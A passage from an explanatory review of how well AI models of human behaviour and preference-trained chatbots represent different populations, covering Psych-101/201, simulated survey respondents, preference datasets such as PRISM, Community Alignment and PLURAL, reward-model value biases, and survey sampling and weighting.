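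Even with the right labels, a difference in NLL would be hard to interpret because some people's choices are less predictable than others'. A perfect model would have an NLL of 0.33 for a group whose members each pick the better of two options 90% of the time, and 0.61 for a group whose members each pick it 70% of the time. To find out whether missing data caused a gap, researchers would need to retrain the model with more people from the group and see whether its predictions for them improved, much as Li and colleagues did with brain scans.

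### Describing a participant to the model

A larger dataset, Psych-201, followed in May 2026. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled it by asking researchers on social media to contribute their data (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026). It has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. The additions include studies of children and adolescents and a study of economic choices in 11 countries. The dataset also includes participants' ages, nationalities and other details where the original researchers recorded them. It is more diverse than Psych-101, but its mix of people depends on which researchers contributed.

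The team used these details to test whether knowing more about a person helps a language model predict that person's choices. They began each transcript with a short interview that gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. They then compared the model's predictions with and without the interview.

The interview made almost no difference. The team measured its benefit with Cohen's d, which divides the average change in NLL by the spread of NLL values. Across the models, d ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. By comparison, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's training on Psych-101 improved predictions by 0.28 on experiments it had not seen. In the original Centaur study, a d of 0.20 corresponded to a change of 0.14 in NLL. On that scale, the largest benefit from the interview would raise a typical probability from 56% to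 less than 57%. The result was similar in the developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This doesn't show that personal details are useless, because the models could already see each person's earlier choices. Suppose that people in one group choose a risky option 60% of the time on average, and people in another group 40%. A sensible model starts from the group's average $m$ and updates it as it sees more choices. If that average counts as much as ten observed choices, then after $n$ choices, $k$ of them risky, the predicted chance of another risky choice is

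$$\frac{10m + k}{10 + n}$$

After $n$ choices, the predictions for two people with the same record but from different groups differ by $2/(10+n)$. That is 20 percentage points on the first choice, 10 points after ten choices and 2 points after 90. Psych-201 has about 125 responses per person, so an average over the whole session could hide a real benefit at the start.

Results from Centaur support this explanation. When Binz and colleagues had it predict each response in two experiments without the earlier ones, its advantage over specialised models disappeared. Centaur therefore got much of its useful information from a person's earlier choices. Researchers predicting someone's answer to a single new question may have no such record, so a description of the person could matter more.

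The test also used models that had never learned how the descriptions relate to choices in these experiments. A model trained on both the choices and the descriptions might learn, for instance, that children explore a game differently from adults. The authors note that Psych-201 makes such training possible. An average can also hide a benefit to a small group. If the interview had an effect of 0.20 for 5% of people and none for the rest, the overall effect would be about 0.01.

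The test also doesn't measure a performance gap, because it compares predictions for the same people with and without a description. Comparing groups within Psych-201 would be difficult. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, point out that no participant in either dataset appears in more than one experiment. If most participants from a country took part in a single experiment, a model might predict their behaviour poorly because of their background or because the task was hard, and the comparison couldn't separate the two. Pooled Alzheimer's data have the same problem when ethnicity is correlated with hospital and scanner.

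The study in 11 countries avoids this problem because everyone did similar tasks. But Psych-201 reserves at most 100 people from each contributed dataset for testing, which is about nine per country if the countries are equally represented. Researchers who train their own model could set aside more people.

### Why a description may not replace data

A description helps only if the model has already learned what it implies about behaviour. In the two-slope example, a model could not work out which slope to use for the minority just from information about who belongs to it.

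A language model has more information to draw on, because its training data includes a great deal of text about most groups, though outsiders may have written much of it. In a study reviewed by Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked models to answer questions as members of various demographic groups. The answers tended to resemble what outsiders expected of a group more than what its own members said.

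Labels can also imply characteristics that researchers did not intend. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, give the example of telling a model that someone is 65. The model may then produce answers as if the person were also retired, in poorer health or on a lower income, although real 65-year-olds differ in all of these. A researcher who changes only the age in the prompt may therefore be changing several implied characteristics at once.

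Even a generally accurate stereotype will give wrong predictions for people who do not fit it. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models are less consistent when they play someone whose opinion conflicts with the rest of the profile, such as a political conservative who favours immigration. Similarly, Greene and colleagues' brain-scan models repeatedly misclassified people whose test scores did not fit the usual profile.

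More specific information can help. Zhang and Ma gave language models different amounts of information about real people, then asked them to predict those people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Predictions correlated less strongly with people's actual answers when the prompts included only demographic details than when they included everything the researchers had on each person. A smaller set of answers closely related to personality worked nearly as well as all the information. The information's relevance to the predicted answers mattered most. That could help explain the Psych-201 result, because someone's education or nationality may reveal little about which slot machine they will choose next.

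### Language models in place of survey respondents

Researchers also ask general language models to answer surveys as if they were people. These simulated participants cost little and respond immediately. Unlike Centaur, these models usually aren't trained specifically on experiments. Researchers have compared their accuracy across countries and demographic groups.

An early study, *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023), compared a GPT model's answers with those of people in many countries. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). Cultural distance therefore accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance between countries. The model is now several generations old, so the figure may not apply to current models.

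Later studies gave models more information about the people they were simulating, but the models still matched people in some countries better than in others. *Beyond WEIRD* reports that GPT-4's simulated participants gave, on average, fairly similar answers to real ones in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But across the full set of questions, correlations with human answers tended to be weaker in the two Gulf countries. Prompting models in people's own language does not always help either. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), models matched the lottery choices of people in Nanjing and Hong Kong less closely when prompted in Chinese than in English.

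The largest such comparison, reported in *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, covers 74 countries. Researchers gave eight models the demographics, location and language of real respondents to a survey about matters such as risk and patience. In a 2026 article that also covers 74 countries, Chen, Wang, Wang and Bhatia concluded that simulated responses are weak proxies for people's economic preferences. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) cite that article in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* as evidence that language models capture differences between countries only weakly.

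For *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans at length and used each transcript to create an agent, a language model that answers as that person. Accuracy varied less between groups for these agents than for agents given only demographics. One likely reason is that an interview can reveal how a person differs from what a model would predict from their group.

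The interviews show the value of collecting data from people. Each agent needed an interview with the person it imitated, so the method cannot represent people whom researchers never recruit. All the participants were American, so the study cannot show whether interviews would reduce gaps between countries.

The usual measure of the agents' accuracy also needs care when used to compare groups. Hullman and colleagues report that the agents were 85% as accurate at reproducing people's answers to a US social survey as the people themselves were two weeks later. To allow for people's inconsistency, this measure divides the share of answers the agents match by the share people repeat, so it can differ between groups even when the agents match the same share in each. For example, if the agents match 68% of the original answers in two groups, their adjusted accuracy is 85% for a group whose members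 repeat 80% of their own answers, but 97% for a group whose members repeat only 70%.

### Which groups the simulations get wrong

Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulations may be less accurate, and their answers less varied, for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and groups that are underrepresented or misrepresented online. They base this on studies from 2023 to 2025, which are evidence of a recurring problem but do not measure the newest models. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues in which people aged 65 and over were among the groups whose opinions the models' default answers matched least well. Describing the target group in the prompt improved the match only modestly for the groups tested, which did not include age groups.

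Newer studies show that simulations can distort the differences between groups in opposite directions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and Zhu (2026) tested four models on US and international survey data. Demographics predicted attitudes far better in the models' responses than they do in real people. In a task about choosing which segment of the public to target, the models exaggerated the differences between segments two- to fourfold. But *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models made groups look too similar. They preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups.

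The studies used different questions and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. Too little variation within the simulated groups could also produce both patterns. Suppose the average answers of two real groups differ by 0.5 points and the standard deviation within each group is 1 point. If a model simulates averages 0.3 points apart, the groups look too similar. But if the standard deviation within each simulated group is also 0.3 points, the averages are a full standard deviation apart, compared with half a standard deviation for the real groups. Group membership would then explain 20% of the variance in the simulated answers, compared with 6% in the real ones.

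Several studies have found this lack of variety, and Zhang and Ma give an example. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, five models that simulated real participants refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A researcher who relied on these models would miss most of the people who refuse, even if the simulated sample had the right mix of ages and ethnic groups.

Part of the reason may be post-training, the final stages in which companies turn a language model into an assistant, often using people's ratings of chatbot answers. Binz and colleagues found that post-training usually made models worse at predicting people's choices in Psych-201. For one family of models, the average harm grew from an effect size of 0.02 in an older generation to 0.16 in a newer one. Less varied answers cannot fully explain this, because the models also became worse at picking each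 person's most likely choice. Researchers often use assistants as simulated participants because they are easy to prompt, but the base models they are built from may predict behaviour better. The study does not show whether base models are any fairer between groups.

Small errors can produce false findings if they differ between groups. Suppose two groups each donate $50 on average, but a model predicts $55 for one and $45 for the other. Its average error is zero, yet a researcher using these predictions would find a $10 difference that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a language model's labels were 90% correct. Regressions using those labels produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

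A model can reproduce an experiment's overall result and still make such errors. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested predictions against 70 experiments with 119,330 participants. All used nationally representative American samples, which removes one kind of representation gap but can't show that the predictions would hold in other countries. Even within the United States, a model could predict the average effect correctly while overestimating it in one group and underestimating it in another.

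### What the newest models reveal about participants

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet published 14 smaller models trained on the same Psych-101 data as Centaur. With enough trainable capacity, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in experiments included in the training data. The paper describes the participants by number and experiment but adds nothing to what the Centaur study disclosed about their backgrounds.

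The two researchers also trained models on one sixteenth, one eighth, one quarter, one half and all of the data. For the largest model, the first doubling lowered NLL by 0.016, and each later doubling lowered it by less, down to 0.008 for the last. They conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little. The result doesn't show whether new kinds of participants would add more, because every sample came from the same 160 experiments and roughly the same mix of people.

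The models also did much worse on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in their training data. Only three of the 14 beat the best language model not trained on psychology data, although all 14 had beaten it on the familiar experiments. High accuracy within the training data was therefore a poor guide to accuracy outside it. This tested the models on unfamiliar tasks, and no comparable test exists yet for unfamiliar populations.

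Chiron, which Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, predicts a person's answers from records such as questionnaires, essays and social media posts. Across 29 areas of behaviour, it correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of people's withheld answers, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general models. The paper reports these results by area of behaviour, not by demographic group. Its limitations section discusses the fixed list of psychological traits, the structured answers and the lack of change over time, but not who supplied the data.

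Chiron's dataset represents fewer real people than its 288,307 "person records" suggest. The records include 27,468 virtual respondents, and others come from artificial questionnaires and stories that the team generated. Some real people may also appear more than once, because the team used several sources for more than one purpose. Many of the real records come from online personality tests and social media, so they leave out people who do not use those services. The data also include the World Values Survey, which covers many countries and could be used to compare accuracy between them.

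The virtual respondents also cannot fill gaps in who took part in the original experiments. Researchers rarely publish each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues took answers from language models and edited them until the averages, spread and experimental effects matched the published results. But these results describe all the participants in each condition together. If the published average is 5, two equally large groups might both average 5, or one might average 4 and the other 6. Matching the overall figures does not show which is true, so any difference the model learns between the groups has to come from something other than the published results.

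## Human preference data used to train language models

Centaur and similar models learn from people's choices to predict what people will choose, while chatbots learn from them to give answers that people like. Developers show raters several answers to the same question, record which one each rater prefers, and train the model to give more answers like those. The recorded choices form a preference dataset. If most raters come from a few countries, the chatbot's value alignment (how well its answers match what a group of people prefers or holds right) may be worse for everyone else. Since 2024, researchers have recruited much broader groups of raters, but they have also found that a broad group is not enough if all the answers raters choose from express the same values.

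### How choices become behaviour

The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used it to make InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that gives each answer a score. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 further to produce answers with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

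Reward models usually assume that only the difference between two answers' scores matters. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a secular answer and 40% a religious one. A reward model matches this split when it scores the secular answer about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4.

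The next step can exaggerate the majority's preference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for an ideally adjusted chatbot:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the chance of giving answer $y$, and $\beta$ is how strongly training weights reward. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 10, a typical setting, the odds of the secular answer become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Even with perfectly representative raters, the chatbot would then give the secular answer 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer the other one.

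Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It uses the change in an answer's probability in place of a reward score. In theory, it produces the same result as training with a reward model, including the exaggeration of majority preferences.

### Who supplied the early data

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors to supply training data for InstructGPT. They wrote that their method aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mainly the contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as those who had. The team did not establish how the model would perform with broader groups.

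*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, includes a voluntary survey of 21 raters. They had a range of nationalities, ages and educational backgrounds, but were more likely to be white and American. Instructions also influenced raters' choices, alongside their own values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the detailed instructions that InstructGPT's contractors received on judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which OpenAI revised as the project went on.

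The PRISM dataset was the first large attempt to broaden participation. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In late 2023, each person held up to six conversations with chatbots, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers did not tell participants what made an answer good, and they linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

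Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that everyone in it spoke English. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report in *PLURAL* that over 65% of the participants were white and more than 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom. Some of this imbalance arose because the team wanted a representative sample of each of those two countries. Each sample needed at least 300 people, so together they took up at least 40% of the 1,500 places and left fewer for other countries. The dataset has nine people from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

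To test how the choice of raters affects other people, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a panel from the American sample, used its average ratings to select one model, and calculated how much various groups would like that model. Panels of 100 men selected models that were worse for the population than those selected by representative panels of the same size. Compared with the representative panels, panels of 100 white people selected models that were slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white.

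That combination is less strange than it looks. Suppose white people rate model A 4 points above model B on average, everyone else rates it 8 points below, and the population is 75% white. Model A's overall lead is

$$0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 8 = 1 \text{ point}$$

A white panel would see a clear 4-point lead and nearly always choose A. A representative panel would see a lead of about 1 point and often choose B by chance. The white panel therefore does slightly better on the overall average, but its choice leaves everyone who is not white 8 points worse off.

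No single model suited most people. Participants preferred the best American choice only 45% of the time when it was compared with three others picked at random.

### When none of the answers fits

Raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply shown is secular, a religious rater's choice shows which one they find least bad, and the model learns nothing about their preference for a religious reply.

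In a study first released in 2025 and revised in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how far people's preferences differ from what models offer. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants answered in their own languages, and each considered 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. For each request, they chose among a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three prepared answers, two expressing opposite values and one in between.

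Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that summarise differences between countries in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established custom, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy. The team scored each choice as 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, people clustered around the middle, with many on every side of it.

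The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which values the answers expressed. In English, the models' average scores fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

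The 41% figure is the share of people whose average scores on both dimensions were at least as high as the lowest model scores. It does not mean that people would choose the models' answers 41% of the time. Some people will also fall outside the models' range by chance. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, each person saw about seven on each, and someone who picked randomly among the three prepared answers would have an average with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The main analysis also excluded every case in which someone preferred the standard Llama answer, and those cases are evidence that people like the answers models already give.

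The shortage of alternatives is firmer evidence, because it does not depend on individual scores. Developers usually collect candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Adding more randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

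To remedy this, they asked one model for all four answers at once, instructing it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose for all four values, although the instruction did not name any.

If each answer independently has probability $p$ of expressing a value, the probability that at least one of $n$ answers expresses it is $1-(1-p)^n$. Coverage of 15% with four answers implies that $p$ is about 4%, and coverage of 30% implies about 8.5%.

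| Value | Coverage, four separate answers | Coverage, four deliberately different answers | Separate answers needed for the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% | 23 |
| Survival | 30% | 53% | 9 |

The last column assumes that $p$ is the same for every request. If some requests almost never produce a traditional answer, raters would have to read even more. Even when the answers are deliberately varied, 40% of the sets contain no traditional answer.

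### What four training methods learned

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether wider coverage helps a model learn. They took the prompts from the PRISM preference dataset and made three versions, with candidate answers from one model sampled repeatedly, from the original 21 models, or from one model asked for variety. GPT-4o then chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, standing in for a rater who held that value. The team used these choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways:

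- Prompt steering put ten examples of preferred answers into the prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- DPO trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) had the model write new answers and rewarded those that the judge preferred to an answer in the dataset.

With ordinary candidate responses, even those from 21 models, none of the methods effectively moved the models towards the chosen value. The fine-tuned models beat the originals in about half of comparisons, no better than chance. With deliberately varied candidates, models trained with the three fine-tuning methods won roughly 70% to 90% of the time, and prompt steering also improved. The gains extended to secular and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. A model also learns little from the choice of the most secular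 response if every candidate is secular.

This experiment shows that a model can learn a signal from varied answers. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the models, so the experiment does not show that people with traditional values would like the result. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with human labels for 86% of 120 test pairs on the secular–traditional dimension, and for 78% on the other dimension. A model asked for a traditional answer could also write a caricature of one, which GPT-4o might still count as traditional.

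### The Community Alignment dataset

Community Alignment is a public dataset of choices by real people, collected with the new sampling method. In each conversation, raters first chose among three deliberately different answers and one standard Llama answer, then continued for up to three more turns. They explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. The table compares Community Alignment with the PRISM preference dataset and HH, a 2022 dataset of answers rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

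| | HH | PRISM preference dataset | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in balanced national samples | None | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

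When many people rate the same prompt, researchers can measure disagreement directly. With one rater per prompt, they can't tell whether two people's ratings differ because of their values or because they rated different prompts.

The 3,603 raters came from a data-labelling platform, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour, and are different people from the survey's 15,000 participants. The balanced samples match on age, gender and ethnicity but, unlike the survey, not on education or region. The raters are therefore less representative than the survey's participants, although the dataset has a much better mix of answers and languages than earlier ones.

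### Turning survey answers into training data

Recruiting raters in every country would be slow and expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues released PLURAL in July 2026, which needs no new raters. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly collected in face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education.

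The team kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. For each person and group of questions, they gave a language model the person's answers and demographic details. The model wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that went against them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

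The paper puts the total at about 500,000 examples, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five dilemmas would give 410,000.

To test the data, Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries. They scored the models' answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and attitudes to hierarchy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared the averages with national profiles from GLOBE, a separate study of about 17,300 middle managers. The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). The abstract describes the reduction as relative to "strong baselines", but the detailed results measure it against the unadapted model.

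| Training data for the India model | Average error | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.304 | – |
| About 5,000 examples based on invented Indian personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 PLURAL examples | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All PLURAL examples for India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The comparison with invented personas is the best evidence that the survey answers matter, because both sets of examples came from the same writing process. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3% across the five countries. Training on Community Alignment helped moderately for India but not for Brazil. On two models from another family, PLURAL reduced the error for Brazil by only 6% to 7%.

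Much of the gain may not be specific to each country. The real profiles of the five countries differ by 0.494 points on average, but the five adapted models differed by only 0.089, or 18% as much. If another country's model was 0.089 from the India model, its error against India's profile would be at most $0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032$, so it would still achieve at least three quarters of the India model's improvement. Training may have moved all five models in a similar direction, perhaps because every PLURAL reply takes a firm side. Supervised fine-tuning preserved up to 30% of the differences between countries, so the training method is partly responsible for how similar the models are.

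In a human evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan chose which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. They chose the adapted model's answers over the original model's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not significant. They chose its answers over those of a model trained on Community Alignment with a probability of 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil.

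These tests used the 36 dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most, so typical answers would probably be harder to tell apart. The evaluators were mostly young men in India and Brazil. Of the 68 in India, 53 were male and 52 were under 30.

The survey behind PLURAL used interviewers to reach people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. But the human test of the finished models relied on Prolific, an online platform that had too few participants in either country for the test to be run there.

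### Does synthetic text add stereotypes?

PLURAL contains survey answers from 2,000 people, but language models wrote all the dilemmas and arguments. A model told only that an elderly woman in Zimbabwe values her family might fill in the rest from stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

In a manual review of 50 random examples, 98% fitted the person's survey answers. Many included accurate local details, such as Japanese ideas about duty to parents, though one placed a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. With only 50 examples reviewed, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, or about 45,000 of 410,000 examples. An example can also contain clichés even if it fits the survey answers.

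Another check compared dilemmas written for similar people in the same country. Only 3.3% of 150,070 pairs scored above 0.75 on a measure of text similarity (maximum 1). The team inspected one pair that scored about 0.75 and found that the two dilemmas shared a broad theme but described different situations. The model was therefore not repeating one story for each group, such as elderly Japanese men, though its stories about a group could still share stereotypes.

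The team also checked whether people within a country remained as varied as in the survey. The distributions matched closely, but the team had first divided all distances by the dataset's average, so the check can't detect a loss of variety that affected every country equally. Such a loss is likely because survey respondents simulated by language models often vary too little.

The checks make crude stereotyping unlikely but do not rule out subtler kinds. A stronger test would be to ask the original respondents, or people like them, whether the replies expressed their views. More synthetic text also cannot make up for the small number of people. If half of a country holds some view, a random sample of 100 people estimates that share with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and writing 20,000 examples from their answers does not reduce that margin.

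### Whose opinions reward models reward

Even when a dataset is good, the model may be already biased toward some opinions before it is trained on that data. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven publicly available reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

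The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order from best to worst matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and low for ethnic groups (0.30). The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, while some religious groups and people with extreme political views ranked low.

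This order is surprising if reward models simply copy educated raters. The measure may explain part of it. A model with no opinion on a yes-or-no question, which gives each answer 50%, would be at a distance of 0.1 from a group that splits 60 to 40 and 0.4 from a group that splits 90 to 10. Groups whose members disagree would therefore look better represented than groups with firm views, whatever those views were. The low rank of people with extreme politics fits this explanation.

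Elle also found that describing the target group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Some of the models rewarded stereotypes. Most of her data date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

Christian and colleagues traced some of these leanings to the language models that developers build reward models from. They examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one rated versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across many such questions, Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. The original language models showed the same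 difference, and it persisted when the team trained new reward models on identical data.

The study shows that two developers could use the same representative raters and still produce models with different values. Single words are a narrow test, though, and the study does not show that the two families would give different advice.

Preference training doesn't automatically make a model fairer between countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports tests of DPO and GRPO with choices made by people and by AI. Neither method systematically improved how accurately models simulated national values, or how equal that accuracy was between countries. PLURAL's gains came from training a separate model for each country on that country's values.

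### Should models reflect values that conflict with human rights?

In some countries, most people hold views that deny others equal rights, so a dataset that matched those countries' values perfectly would include such views. Agarwal and colleagues left them in PLURAL. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to jobs than women, the dataset contains replies arguing for that position. The researchers argue that a dataset should record values as they are, and that others should decide how to use it.

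In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) argue that better cultural representation can make models' answers more discriminatory. They gave five models questions from the World Values Survey and measured how closely the answers matched those of people in WEIRD countries. They then used votes from three language models to judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters.

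| Model | Link with Western countries | Universal Declaration | Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

BLOOM, the least Western model, had the most violations of the Universal Declaration, and GPT-4 had the fewest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Western alignment is not always harmful. But the pattern is weak even among these five models, which are now several generations old. GPT-3.5, the most Western, did worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters, and almost the same as Qwen under the Universal Declaration. GPT-4 was also more capable than BLOOM, and that alone could explain its results.

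Some of the violations are doubtful too. The judges counted GPT-4's and BLOOM's answers that opposition candidates are fairly often prevented from running for office as a violation of political rights, but this describes a problem without endorsing it. Other violations are clearer, such as the answers from Llama-3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

The case for reflecting local values is that a chatbot used worldwide will otherwise spread the norms of the few countries that supply its raters and developers. Many differences in values also don't involve rights. For example, a religious reply to a grieving person or advice that puts family before career harms nobody. Rights are also recognized outside the West, as the regional charters show, so developers can protect them without imposing American opinions on everything else.

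The argument against matching a model to national opinion is that the user may not share the majority's view. Suppose 60% of a country believes that a husband should decide whether his wife works, and a woman there asks a chatbot whether to accept a job. A model that matches national opinion would tell her to obey her husband 60% of the time, and a model with ordinary preference training would perhaps do so nearly always. She may belong to the other 40%, and she has to live with the consequences of the advice. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar concern when they ask whether feedback is legitimate if it conflicts with other people's interests.

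Some of the dispute comes from treating different aims as one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. A model can present the range of views that people hold, follow a perspective that the user specifies, or give each answer as often as the population does. The woman in the example could learn from the first kind of model that many people around her would object, and why others disagree, without being told to obey. The third kind is useful for predicting survey results but hard to defend as a way to give advice.

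Wu and Bodhwani also show that a model can match a country's average preference while getting the groups within it completely wrong. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, a model that swaps the two percentages still matches the national figure of 50%. The same problem could arise with women and men, or with a religious majority and minority.

Training on PLURAL changed the models' answers on most cultural dimensions but hardly changed them on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may make it harder to shift the models toward less egalitarian answers. Zhou and colleagues propose making such limits explicit through Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They also suggest including public feedback, but expect this approach to resolve the tension only partly. Their annotators disagreed about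 whether not wanting drug users as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference, and a written principle would have to apply one answer to everyone.

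## Recruiting and weighting more representative samples

Researchers can close a representation gap by recruiting different people, or limit its effect by giving more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. Among large cohorts, ABCD recruited through schools, with demographic targets, and weighted the sample afterwards. UK Biobank mailed millions of invitations and enrolled the small share of people who accepted. The US All of Us Research Program set out to recruit mainly from groups that earlier medical studies had neglected.

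### Sampling designs and weights

In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection, so a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply about 50 of every 1,000 people. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and draws randomly within each one, so researchers can set the number from each group in advance. If they need to know more about the small group, they can oversample it, for example by drawing 300 of its members instead of 50 while still drawing 950 other people. This multiplies each member's chance of selection by six, so researchers can give each member's data one sixth the weight of other people's when they calculate an average for the whole population.

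Quota sampling also sets how many people to recruit from each group, but recruiters fill each quota with whoever is available. A quota of 300 rural families may fill up with those who live closest to the scanner. The sample then has the right share of rural families, but nobody knows what chance each family had of being selected. Brain studies often have a similar problem even when they start from a random list, because people can refuse to take part.

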